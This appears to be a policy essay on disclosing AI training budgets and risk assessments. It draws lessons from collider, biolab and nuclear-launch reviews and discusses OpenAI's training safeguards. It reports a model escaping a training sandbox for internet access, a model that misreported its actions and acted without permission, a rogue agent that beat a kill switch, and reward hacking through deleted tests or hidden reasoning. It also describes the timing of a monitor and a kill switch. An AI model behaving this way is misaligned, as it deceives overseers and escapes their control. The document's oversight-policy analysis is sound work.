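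Readers mistakenly compared the cost of a final run with a company's overall costs. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips during its history. That sum isn't the cost of V3 either, since the chips served many purposes and kept some of their value.

The misreading happened again in September 2025, when a paper in *Nature* put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours at the same rate of $2 each. The figure covered only the later training that taught an existing model, V3, to reason. Anyone starting from scratch would also have had to pay for V3 and for the experiments behind both models.

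DeepSeek's method for V3 would give the invented project a headline cost of $432 million, less than a seventh of the $3.2 billion subtotal, and its method for R1 would give $267 million. A developer could truthfully publish either figure to look efficient, or announce the $4 billion it paid for chips to impress investors with its scale. The simplest protection is to require developers to publish every cost beside the same list of budget lines, with a zero or "not included" for anything they left out.

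### How much of the money goes to safety

Safety testing and outside review together cost $70 million in the invented budget, or 2.2% of the subtotal. That percentage is a poor measure of how seriously the developer takes danger, because the developer can change it a great deal without changing its work.

Suppose 15% of the staff budget, or $90 million, pays people who study how to make models safer. Suppose also that $130 million of the experiments budget pays for their computation, and $40 million of the reinforcement learning budget goes to teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. If the developer moves all of this into the safety category, the category rises from $70 million to $330 million, or 10% of the total budget. If it counts only the outside reviewers, the share is 0.5%. If it leaves the costs where they are and compares the $70 million with the main run alone, the share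 is 11%.

Some spending is hard to classify, even for a developer that wants to be accurate. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something dangerous, and also makes it easier to sell. Protecting the weights from thieves serves both the public and the company's profits. The best rule is probably to count as safety spending only work that the developer would not have done for commercial reasons, but only the developer knows which work that is, and it has an interest in the answer. A stricter rule would be easier to check. It would count tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, monitoring of internal use, and outside review, and list mixed-purpose work on a separate line.

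The percentage also falls when a project grows but its testing stays the same. If the main run cost twice as much, for example, the share would drop from 2.2% to 1.8%. Larger models may well need more testing, so it would be reasonable to ask about the drop, but it isn't evidence of neglect. Dollar amounts and staff time, listed by activity, would be more useful than a percentage.

Such a list would help settle arguments that now depend on how people read a company's prose. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal business to investors. If he is right, the company may be spending more on safety than its prospectus suggests, but outsiders cannot tell unless its budget has a line for safety.

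### What readers could learn about risk

A budget could show how much larger a developer's next training project is than its last. If the last one used 200 million chip-hours and the next will use 783 million, officials have reason to prepare for a more capable model. But they shouldn't treat a small budget as reassuring. DeepSeek spent very little on the additional training for R1, yet the model became much more capable because that training built on an expensive model that already existed. Officials would therefore need to know about any existing model a project builds on, as well as the training it adds.

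The budget could also show what a pause would cost. If the invented developer paused its main run for two weeks to investigate a worrying test result, it would pay $101 million for the chips, more than its entire testing and review budget. Managers under that pressure may be inclined to explain the result away. A developer that had publicly set aside money for a pause would be more believable when it promised to stop. The pause would cost less if the developer could use the chips to serve customers. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has available, so a pause might cost a company in that position much less than the rental bill.

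Comparing the planned budget with the actual costs is likely to be more informative than looking at either alone. Suppose the developer gave officials its budget in the notice of December 2026 and published a closing report a year later, which showed that reinforcement learning had cost $700 million instead of $400 million and safety testing $30 million instead of $55 million. The project would have finished at $3.4 billion, well within its $3.8 billion budget, so readers who saw only the totals would conclude that it had gone well. The individual lines would lead them to ask why the developer had nearly halved its spending on safety testing while doing far more reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behaviour hard to predict. There may be a good reason, such as cheaper automated tests, and the developer should have to give it in the closing report.

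The early version could be less detailed than the final one. Before training, the public might see the planned amounts for testing and review and a range for the total, while officials see every line. The closing report could add the other figures, which should have lost most of their commercial value by then. If a developer still objects to publishing the cost of its experiments, it could round the figure to the nearest $500 million, which would still show that the main training run was only a small part of the project.

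Even a detailed budget can't show the public whether the model is dangerous. The $55 million for testing might have paid for excellent tests that found a serious problem, or for poor ones that found nothing. A very expensive programme can still miss a flaw in the safeguards that would cost almost nothing to find and take a few days to fix. The budget shows how much opportunity people had to look for danger, but the public needs the risk assessment to learn what they found.

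## How publicly funded laboratories report danger and have it reviewed

When publicly funded research could harm people outside the project, the agencies responsible have to account for the danger as well as the cost. They have done so for particle colliders, high-containment laboratories (buildings designed to keep dangerous germs in) and rockets carrying plutonium. The organisation that wanted the project usually commissioned the first risk assessment. The cases differ mainly in who checked that assessment and whether the project had to wait for the check to finish.

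### The Brookhaven committee

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory collides gold nuclei at almost the speed of light. In July 1999, about a year before the collider started running, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but that such a machine might conceivably produce something called a strangelet. Eric Johnson's law article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) finds it ironic that an attempt to calm people seems to have started the larger controversy.

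A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged one could attract nuclei, convert them into strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to collect the safety arguments in one report. The other three worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Yale, and all four had research grants from the Department of Energy, which also paid for the collider. They reported in autumn 1999. The revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, finds no reason to delay the collider.

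The committee considered whether a collision might create black holes or strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, or tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Strangelets would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, a collision could make such a lump, and the lump were negatively charged. The committee gave theoretical reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

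### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists did not want to depend on theory alone, so they also looked for evidence from natural collisions. Cosmic rays are fast particles, mostly atomic nuclei, that travel through space and hit planets and stars, often with more energy than any collider provides. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, they should have done so long ago.

The argument is simplest for the collapse of empty space, because the effect would reach us from almost anywhere. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions have already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 in ten years. Dividing this by 10^47 gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^-36 on the probability of disaster.

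Strangelets are harder to rule out using cosmic rays, because RHIC's two beams meet head-on and what they produce can be almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it produces flies on at high speed and may break up before it can do damage. The committee considered cosmic rays hitting the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it and plenty of iron on its surface. It assumed that only one strangelet in a million would survive being slowed down there, and then asked how closely the natural collisions had to resemble those at RHIC.

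| Natural collisions that count | Number on the Moon, after allowing for break-up | Upper limit on the risk over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy | 10^22 | 1 in 50 billion |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at lower energy | 10^17 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^11 | No useful limit |

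The first limit comes from dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by 10^22. The last row leaves about as many natural collisions as RHIC would make, so the Moon's survival is almost no evidence that RHIC is safe. The committee preferred the first row because theory suggests that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies. A reader who distrusted the theory would have to use a lower row.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, published at about the same time, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz tried to avoid the speed problem by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space, where some of the products would move slowly. Newly forming stars would sweep up any strangelets among these products and then explode. The observed number of exploding stars gave an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the risk over RHIC's life. But a strangelet that lasted a ten-millionth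 of a second could be dangerous in a laboratory and still decay long before a star collected it.

### CERN's two reports

CERN's managers asked for a similar study before the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider started. Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) wrote *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, a 14-page report that CERN published, and found no danger. Five of the six authors worked outside CERN, at institutions in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany.

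CERN's managers commissioned an update to the 2003 safety report as the start of the Large Hadron Collider approached. Four of the update's five authors belonged to CERN's own theory division, and the fifth worked at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. The 2008 report was therefore less independent than the 2003 one, although it contained far more evidence.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) begin *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* with the cosmic rays that have at least as much energy as the collider's protons. About 250,000 of these hit the Earth every second, and more than 3 × 10^22 have hit it since it formed. About 10^17 collisions would occur in each of the collider's two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of at least 100,000 Large Hadron Collider programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

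The speed problem applies here too. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might stay. The report answers in layers:

- Black holes this small should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that most physicists accept but nobody has observed.
- If that were wrong, most of these black holes would have an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of them, with no visible effect.
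- If they were somehow stable and neutral as well, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Black holes that could eat the Earth quickly would have destroyed such stars, and astronomers can still see them.

The paper based its argument about strangelets on results from RHIC, which had been running since 2000. RHIC's collisions behaved like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, so hot that a strangelet would be extremely unlikely to form. CERN's collisions would be at least as hot, so they should produce fewer strangelets, if any. The paper added that the first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for an initial test of the furnace model, and that experimenters would analyse this among their first results. A risk assessment is easier to trust when it specifies which early result would undermine it, and there is no obvious reason why AI developers couldn't do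 the same.

The president of the CERN Council then asked its Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion, and five of the committee's 20 outside scientists examined the documents. CERN's four-page *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names the five and endorses the conclusions. It adds that the argument from white dwarfs covers this collider but would need more work before it could be applied to a much more powerful one.

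The reviewers answered to CERN's member states rather than its managers, which makes this a good example of independent review, but they too were particle and nuclear physicists. The Brookhaven report cites earlier work by one of them, Peter Braun-Munzinger. The reviewers were well qualified to find an error in the physics, but less likely to ask how much risk the public should accept.

The report was also peer reviewed and appeared in a journal on 5 September 2008, five days before the first beams circulated. In its announcement, CERN (2008) quoted Robert Aymar, who had led the review of the collider's costs and was now director-general, calling any suggestion of risk "pure fiction". This was a poor summary of the report, which had treated the suggestion seriously enough to test it against neutron stars.

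### How small is small enough?

Jaffe and colleagues did not say what probability would be acceptable and said they were not attempting a risk analysis. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, thought somebody should have done so. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people who would die. With six billion people alive, a limit of 1 in 50 million allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and the committee's weakest useful limit, 1 in 100,000, allows for up to 60,000. Kent doubted that politicians would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

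As Kent stresses, these are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. But when a limit is the only evidence, he thinks we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high.

He then compared the limits with official policy on other dangers. British rules for nuclear waste limited the risk of an accident that might kill about five people to one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone gives a limit of about 10^-15 a year. Counting the people who would otherwise live during the next billion years lowers the limit by a factor of ten million, to 10^-22.

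According to Kent, the first version of the Brookhaven report gave a weakest limit on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee refined its calculations and removed the reassurance. As he understood it, the government had partly relied on the first version when it let RHIC proceed, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the first version.

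One possible reply to Kent is that he counts the harm of a catastrophe but ignores the benefits of the research. He partly accepts this, but points out that the laboratories had claimed the risk was negligible, which is different from claiming it was worth taking. Another is that his limits on acceptable risk would stop almost every human activity. Kent replies that nobody had tried very hard to reduce these risks, and that more theoretical work and a cautious start could probably have lowered the upper limits on RHIC's risk a good deal.

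Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. De Rujula, who led a CERN panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Governments do make this calculation for smaller dangers, so he needed to justify his remark.

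Kent wanted limits on acceptable risk to be agreed before an experiment, and wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. CERN, to its credit, provided some of his funding.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk report gives the probability of disaster if its reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what a reader should do about the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

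P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The calculation is:

(10^-9 × 0.9999) + (10^-3 × 10^-4) ≈ 1.01 × 10^-7

The result is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it. Even a claimed risk of zero would leave the result at about one in 10 million.

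A 1 in 10,000 chance that the report contains a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The argument about exploding stars has around 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

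A risk assessment can fail in three ways. The background theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. The 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Its designers were highly competent and knew the stakes, but they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

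The 1999 collider report dismissed the risk of black holes by assuming that gravity was far too weak to form them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how advances in string theory undermined that assumption. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the argument for safety then shifted to Hawking radiation in 2003 and to evidence from stars in 2008. The conclusion stayed the same each time. That could mean that the danger was never real and physicists kept finding better evidence, or that they would have defended the collider whatever the evidence. The 2008 evidence makes the first explanation much more likely, but the 1999 argument alone was not a sound basis for reassurance.

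Ord and colleagues describe another flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom found after RHIC had been running for five years. Nobody could observe that their own planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from the Large Hadron Collider would have to be if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term of the formula, which is the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would have to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the chance of a flawed argument were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They did not think anyone had shown this, and wanted a group from several disciplines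 to work on it before the collider ran.

The physicists had replied to worries of this kind in their own reports. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that no limit is possible if critics may assume any physics they like, and that the assumptions needed to escape the limits from the Moon and the stars would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. This is a fair point about the least certain number in the formula, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Even if the cosmic-ray argument failed, all four unlikely conditions for a strangelet disaster would still have to hold, so a physicist could reasonably put that chance far below 0.15%.

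The formula also shows why several arguments are better than one. If a second, independent argument also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 100 million. The second term would fall to 10^-11, and the total would return to roughly the claimed one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 black-hole analysis for layering arguments in this way, though arguments that share an assumption can fail together.

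### The livestock laboratory in Kansas

Collider risks are almost entirely theoretical. Germs do escape from laboratories, so assessors have accident records, but they can still disagree enormously.

The US Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study livestock diseases and replace an old one on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. The main worry was foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very quickly among cattle and pigs, and the new site was in the middle of cattle country. Congress held back construction money until the department had assessed the risk and the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had reviewed the assessment.

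The department's 2010 assessment estimated a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory during 50 years of operation, or about 2.4% a year if the risk is spread evenly. An outbreak would cost between $9 billion and $50 billion. The council's reviewers found serious weaknesses in the methods and thought the true risk could be higher.

Congress asked for another assessment. By 2012 the department had a more complete design with better safeguards, and its new estimate was 0.11% over 50 years, more than 600 times lower than before. The council reviewed this assessment too and thought the work had improved. But it found the very low figure unconvincing, because the assessors had assumed that staff would make very few mistakes, underestimated how much virus might be available to escape, and not properly accounted for failures that could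 happen together. It concluded that the assessment was not an adequate basis for judging the risk.

The formula shows how much such a dispute matters. A reader who gave the 2012 assessment a 90% chance of being sound, and thought the old figure of 70% would apply otherwise, would put the combined risk at 0.9 × 0.11% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 7%. That is probably too pessimistic, because the design had improved, but the review makes a figure close to 0.11% hard to justify.

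The reviews led to a second assessment and drew attention to the assumptions about human error, but they did not produce an agreed number. Congress later paid for construction, and the laboratory opened in 2023. The public could at least read both the department's figure and the reasons for doubting it.

### Boston University's laboratory

Boston University built a laboratory to study the most dangerous human diseases in a crowded part of the city, mostly with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Neighbours sued. The NIH produced an extra risk assessment in 2007, and the state of Massachusetts asked the National Research Council for its opinion.

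The council found that the draft was not sound and credible. The draft had not properly worked out the worst cases, and it concentrated on diseases that do not spread easily between people. This made an urban site look about as safe as a rural one. The reviewers wanted the NIH to consider more contagious diseases and to compare the urban site fairly with the alternatives.

The NIH set up an expert panel and started again. This time the council commented on the plans during the work, so its reviewers could object to a method before the assessors had spent years on it. The final assessment, published in 2012, covered 13 disease agents and compared the Boston site with a suburban and a rural one. It found low risk to the public at all three.

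The building had been ready since 2008, but research at the highest level of containment began only in 2018, after more litigation and local approvals. Much of this expensive delay might have been avoided if the NIH had asked for criticism of the method before construction, though opponents of outside review could cite the delay as evidence for their position.

### Rockets that carry plutonium

Launches that carry nuclear material go through a standing review procedure, so no new committee is needed when the public becomes alarmed. Some American spacecraft get their electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, which is dangerous if people inhale it as fine dust. NASA publishes an environmental impact statement, and the mission must produce a detailed safety analysis, which specialists from several agencies review before anyone authorises the launch.

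NASA's published figures are fairly easy to understand. For the Curiosity rover, launched in 2011, it estimated a 1 in 220 chance of an accident that released plutonium during the mission. For Perseverance, launched in 2020, it estimated a 1 in 960 chance of such an accident during the launch. Most of these accidents would release little plutonium, so NASA also estimates doses and health effects.

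A presidential memorandum of August 2019 sorted launches into three tiers by the amount of radioactive material and the possible harm. Agency heads can approve launches in the lower tiers, but the president or a delegate must authorise the most hazardous. The memorandum also set limits in advance, which is close to what Kent wanted for colliders. The chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public to more than 25 rem, a large dose of radiation, should be no greater than 1 in 100,000. That limit may be too loose or too strict, but a mission's managers can't choose it after seeing their own results.

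Launch assessors can also learn from past failures. An American satellite failed to reach orbit in 1964, and its generator burned up and scattered plutonium through the upper atmosphere. Engineers redesigned later generators to survive re-entry. When another launch failed in 1968, a recovery team found the generator intact on the sea floor, and the fuel went into a later mission.

### What AI developers could copy

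The Kansas and Boston reviews had more influence than a report that a laboratory commissions for itself, because people outside the projects could delay them. Congress controlled the money for the Kansas project, and the courts and local officials could hold up the one in Boston. At Brookhaven, the laboratory and the department that funded it made the decision themselves. None of the AI laws described earlier requires an outside reviewer to approve a training run before it starts, and private developers don't depend on a legislature for their money.

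Choosing reviewers with the right expertise is harder. The collider reviewers understood the physics but worked in the field they were reviewing, and Kent's main objection was about how much risk is acceptable, a question on which they had no special authority. An AI review would need some people who can find flaws in an evaluation and others who can judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The first group may be harder to find outside the companies than physicists were to find outside CERN.

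The largest difference between risk assessments for colliders and for frontier AI is in the evidence. Cosmic rays have caused high-energy collisions for billions of years, which helps physicists limit their estimates of collider risk, but nature provides no comparable evidence about what a new AI model will do. The closest substitute is the record of earlier models, similar to CERN's use of results from RHIC. That record is useful when a model is only slightly more capable than the last, but it becomes weaker evidence with every large jump in capability, much as the white dwarf argument would at higher energies. A few years of use without a catastrophe is also very little experience.

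*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that if tiny probabilities count, people could justify forbidding almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. It accepts that these probabilities come largely from experts' judgement, but regards relying on such judgement as common and unavoidable in risk management.

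The chance that a safety argument is flawed still matters at these higher probabilities, because the tests are less reliable than the physics. Suppose a developer claims a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will cause a catastrophe during internal use. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, and a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe if they did, and otherwise accepts the developer's figure. The total is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 1 in 210, nearly five times the developer's figure. Having a second team test the model in a different way could reduce this total more than having the developer repeat its own tests. The published report should include the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability.

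## Writing the risk assessment of a training project

A developer needs a first version of its risk assessment before the main training run starts, and has to revise it for as long as anyone uses the model or stores its weights. It can't finish the assessment before the run, the way physicists mostly could before they switched on a collider, because further training keeps changing what the model does.

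### What the assessment has to cover

The assessment covers six subjects, and the questions change as the project goes on.

| Subject | Before the main run | During training | Internal use and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Forecast for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Tests at fixed points, compared with the forecast | Tests with the tools that users will have |
| Misaligned behaviour | Ways the practice tasks could reward cheating | Cheating found, and how the scoring contributed | Incidents in real work, compared with test results |
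| Containment | What agents could reach from the training environment | Attempts to get out, and how fast staff stopped them | Access to the internet, messages and code |
| Theft | Who can copy the weights | Protection of saved versions | Unusual access, and what a thief could do |
| Internal use | Planned tasks and users | Early versions that generate data or grade other models | Effects on code, research and later models |
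| Stopping | Results that would halt the run, and who can halt it | Each time a condition was met, and what followed | Conditions for withdrawing access |

Before the main training run, a developer can only forecast the risks, and it should make the forecast specific enough for later tests to contradict. Those tests may also miss some of a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, because better tools may reveal more. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

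Reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to raise its score, is a common source of misaligned behaviour. For example, a model might delete a failing software test instead of fixing the code. The assessment should estimate how many training tasks would reward such behaviour, because the developer can fix those tasks before reinforcement learning begins.

Theft of a saved intermediate version matters as much as theft of the finished model, because a version from before safety training would have most of the finished model's abilities and few of its refusals.

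A risk assessment should describe the containment barriers and include evidence of attempts to break them. OpenAI was already tightening its research environments after the Hugging Face break-in when, on 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited an error in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Because pausing is expensive, a developer should decide what would justify it before a training run starts.

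OpenAI's rules give two examples of stopping conditions. After July it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. It also introduced an emergency rule, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the concern surfaces, and the assessment should cover what it could do in that time.

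### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Most developers publish risk assessment material in system cards. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned after the Hugging Face break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thinks the company concentrates on fixing problems after they emerge. A system card released with the finished product can do little to change that.

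GPT-6.1 Astra shows the difference between the three forms. OpenAI cancelled its release in September 2026 after the model proved less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to carry on with tasks without asking for permission. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI still hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. A system card tied to release would never be required for this model. A regular company-wide risk report would have to describe the model and the plans for its base model. A safety case would have to argue that the next run on that base model was acceptably safe, given what had gone wrong in the last one.

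Anthropic has gone furthest with risk reports. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that its models would carry out sabotage, which it judged very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside group, published a review alongside it that pointed out weaknesses in the reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around risk reports, and it plans to publish one every three to six months.

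OpenAI publishes system cards and has issued a framework for reporting misalignment with six initial reports, which appear in the list of publications in OpenAI's *Safety Systems*. Its governance framework also requires it to write something close to a short safety case, explaining why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

Google DeepMind publishes model cards, and with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 it added a separate report on the thresholds in its safety framework. In its February 2025 framework, Meta commits to stop developing a model at the "critical" risk level until it can reduce the risk. xAI's August 2025 framework is unusual in setting numerical pass marks, one of which allows a model to lie in almost half the cases on an honesty test. All three companies organise their assessments mainly around capabilities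 and deployment, so readers learn less about projects still under way.

### The dispute over safety cases

Redwood Research, which works on AI risk, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that a company asked to show its project is safe is likely to give a poor account of the danger. Researchers who have to write a safety case start looking for reasons why the model is safe. They would also be under pressure to make the case look good, because their company would probably go ahead even if they failed to show the model was safe. Redwood doesn't expect safety cases to deal seriously with the dangers that worry it most.

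Preferably, the report would collect all the significant evidence on both sides, including the company's record of keeping its commitments, incidents and mistakes that could have been worse, interviews with employees about the risks they expect, and dangers that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. It would not have to give an overall level of risk, because experts disagree so much about that level that readers may be better off with the evidence than with the company's conclusion.

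The main objection is about the burden of proof. A developer controls most of the evidence and may avoid looking for more. A lack of evidence is a reason to pause if the developer has to prove safety, but it lets the project continue if critics have to prove danger. Redwood accepts that developers should carry the burden, but predicts that they would respond with bad safety cases and that nobody would be persuaded to stop them because a safety case was bad. Redwood would let the company include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it, and would expect the company to admit when it could no longer make a convincing one.

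Feakins and colleagues argue, from the perspective of safety engineering, that work on safety cases for AI has borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers didn't find a problem. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are one part of the evidence. For a frontier model, the equivalent decisions might include changing the training data to limit knowledge of weapons, or thinking hard before choosing a design that performs better but whose reasoning people can't read.

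They also want developers to record the residual risk that remains after every safeguard, and to name a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. British safety regulation expects the owner to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what managers had already decided. Feakins and colleagues think Redwood's criticism largely describes that failure, since a proper safety case would gather evidence of risk throughout development.

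That defence would be stronger if researchers had shown that good safety cases prevent accidents. In 2020 Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found a large literature on how to write and review safety cases but very little on whether they work. (Habli also co-wrote the 2026 criticism.) The method may also not apply to advanced AI at all. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that an engineer first draws a boundary around the system and states the conditions in which it will operate, and argues that for very capable AI this quickly leads to unsolved scientific problems. A training run is probably the easiest place to try, because the developer owns or controls the cluster and can list every connection that crosses the boundary, whereas a general-purpose model on sale to the public has no such boundary.

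The two forms can be used together if they serve different purposes. Managers need a safety case when they decide whether a particular run may start, since by default it shouldn't. A risk report is better for the public because it contains the safety case, the objections to it and the evidence that didn't fit it. Redwood suggests that full risk reports might wait until AI can substantially speed up AI research, by something like 50 per cent, or do an entry-level technical job. But it wants companies to start practising well before anyone has to rely on the reports, which seems wise because many of the details are untested.

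### OpenAI's rules for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 are a more detailed attempt to do this for training. Their three parts cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of incidents.

The technical part starts with the practice tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's recommendation to clean these tasks using AI agents and human reviewers, and to penalise models that exploit flaws in the tasks. The automatic scorers should not see a model's written reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well and hides what it is doing. OpenAI also wants developers to attack their own sandboxes (isolated test environments)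 using saved versions of the model in training, and to include every service the model could reach.

Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* names the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run would also cover the safety case and any incidents. This should make them care about both, though managers whose pay depends on incidents also have a reason to classify fewer events as incidents.

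OpenAI recommends storing the agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter afterwards, so that investigators have reliable records. Investigators should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went. If the model had generated training data or graded another model's answers, the developer might have to remove its influence from a project that otherwise looked unaffected.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the account to internal and external deployment and said that a model needs a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use the model, it has access to far more, and OpenAI depends more on alignment and on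 controls built into the surrounding systems.

OpenAI's text leaves some doubt about who decides, because its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards, "may" review the determinations. Readers of a published assessment would need to know whether the group reviewed that model. Feakins and colleagues would probably also object to a separate case for each stage, because a decision about training data can cause a problem in internal use. A single assessment that the developer keeps updating would make such connections easier to see.

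OpenAI has at least tied its safety cases to the system that controls access to its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case and an identifier from a system called Control Room. Each time the job needs output from the model, the computers running the model check that the job still has permission. When someone withdraws permission, the output stops within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, it denies every request. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results or how often it has used the system. An earlier "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Robinson, so an assessment that relies on a kill switch should include the results of drills.

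### A template

The six parts below would suit each subject in the assessment.

| Part | What the developer writes | What a reader should distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that evidence could disprove, for a named model version, setting and period | "The model is safe" |
| Evidence | Tests, number of attempts, failures, who ran them, and whether a model helped | Only the tests that went well |
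| Confidence | A probability or range, with the chance that the argument itself is flawed | A bare "low" or "high" |
| Unresolved problems | Known gaps, each with a person responsible and a date | An empty box |
| Dissent | Objections in the objectors' own words, and the managers' reply | "The team agreed" |
| Decision and decider | What may go ahead, until when, who approved it, who could have refused, and what would reverse it | An unnamed committee |

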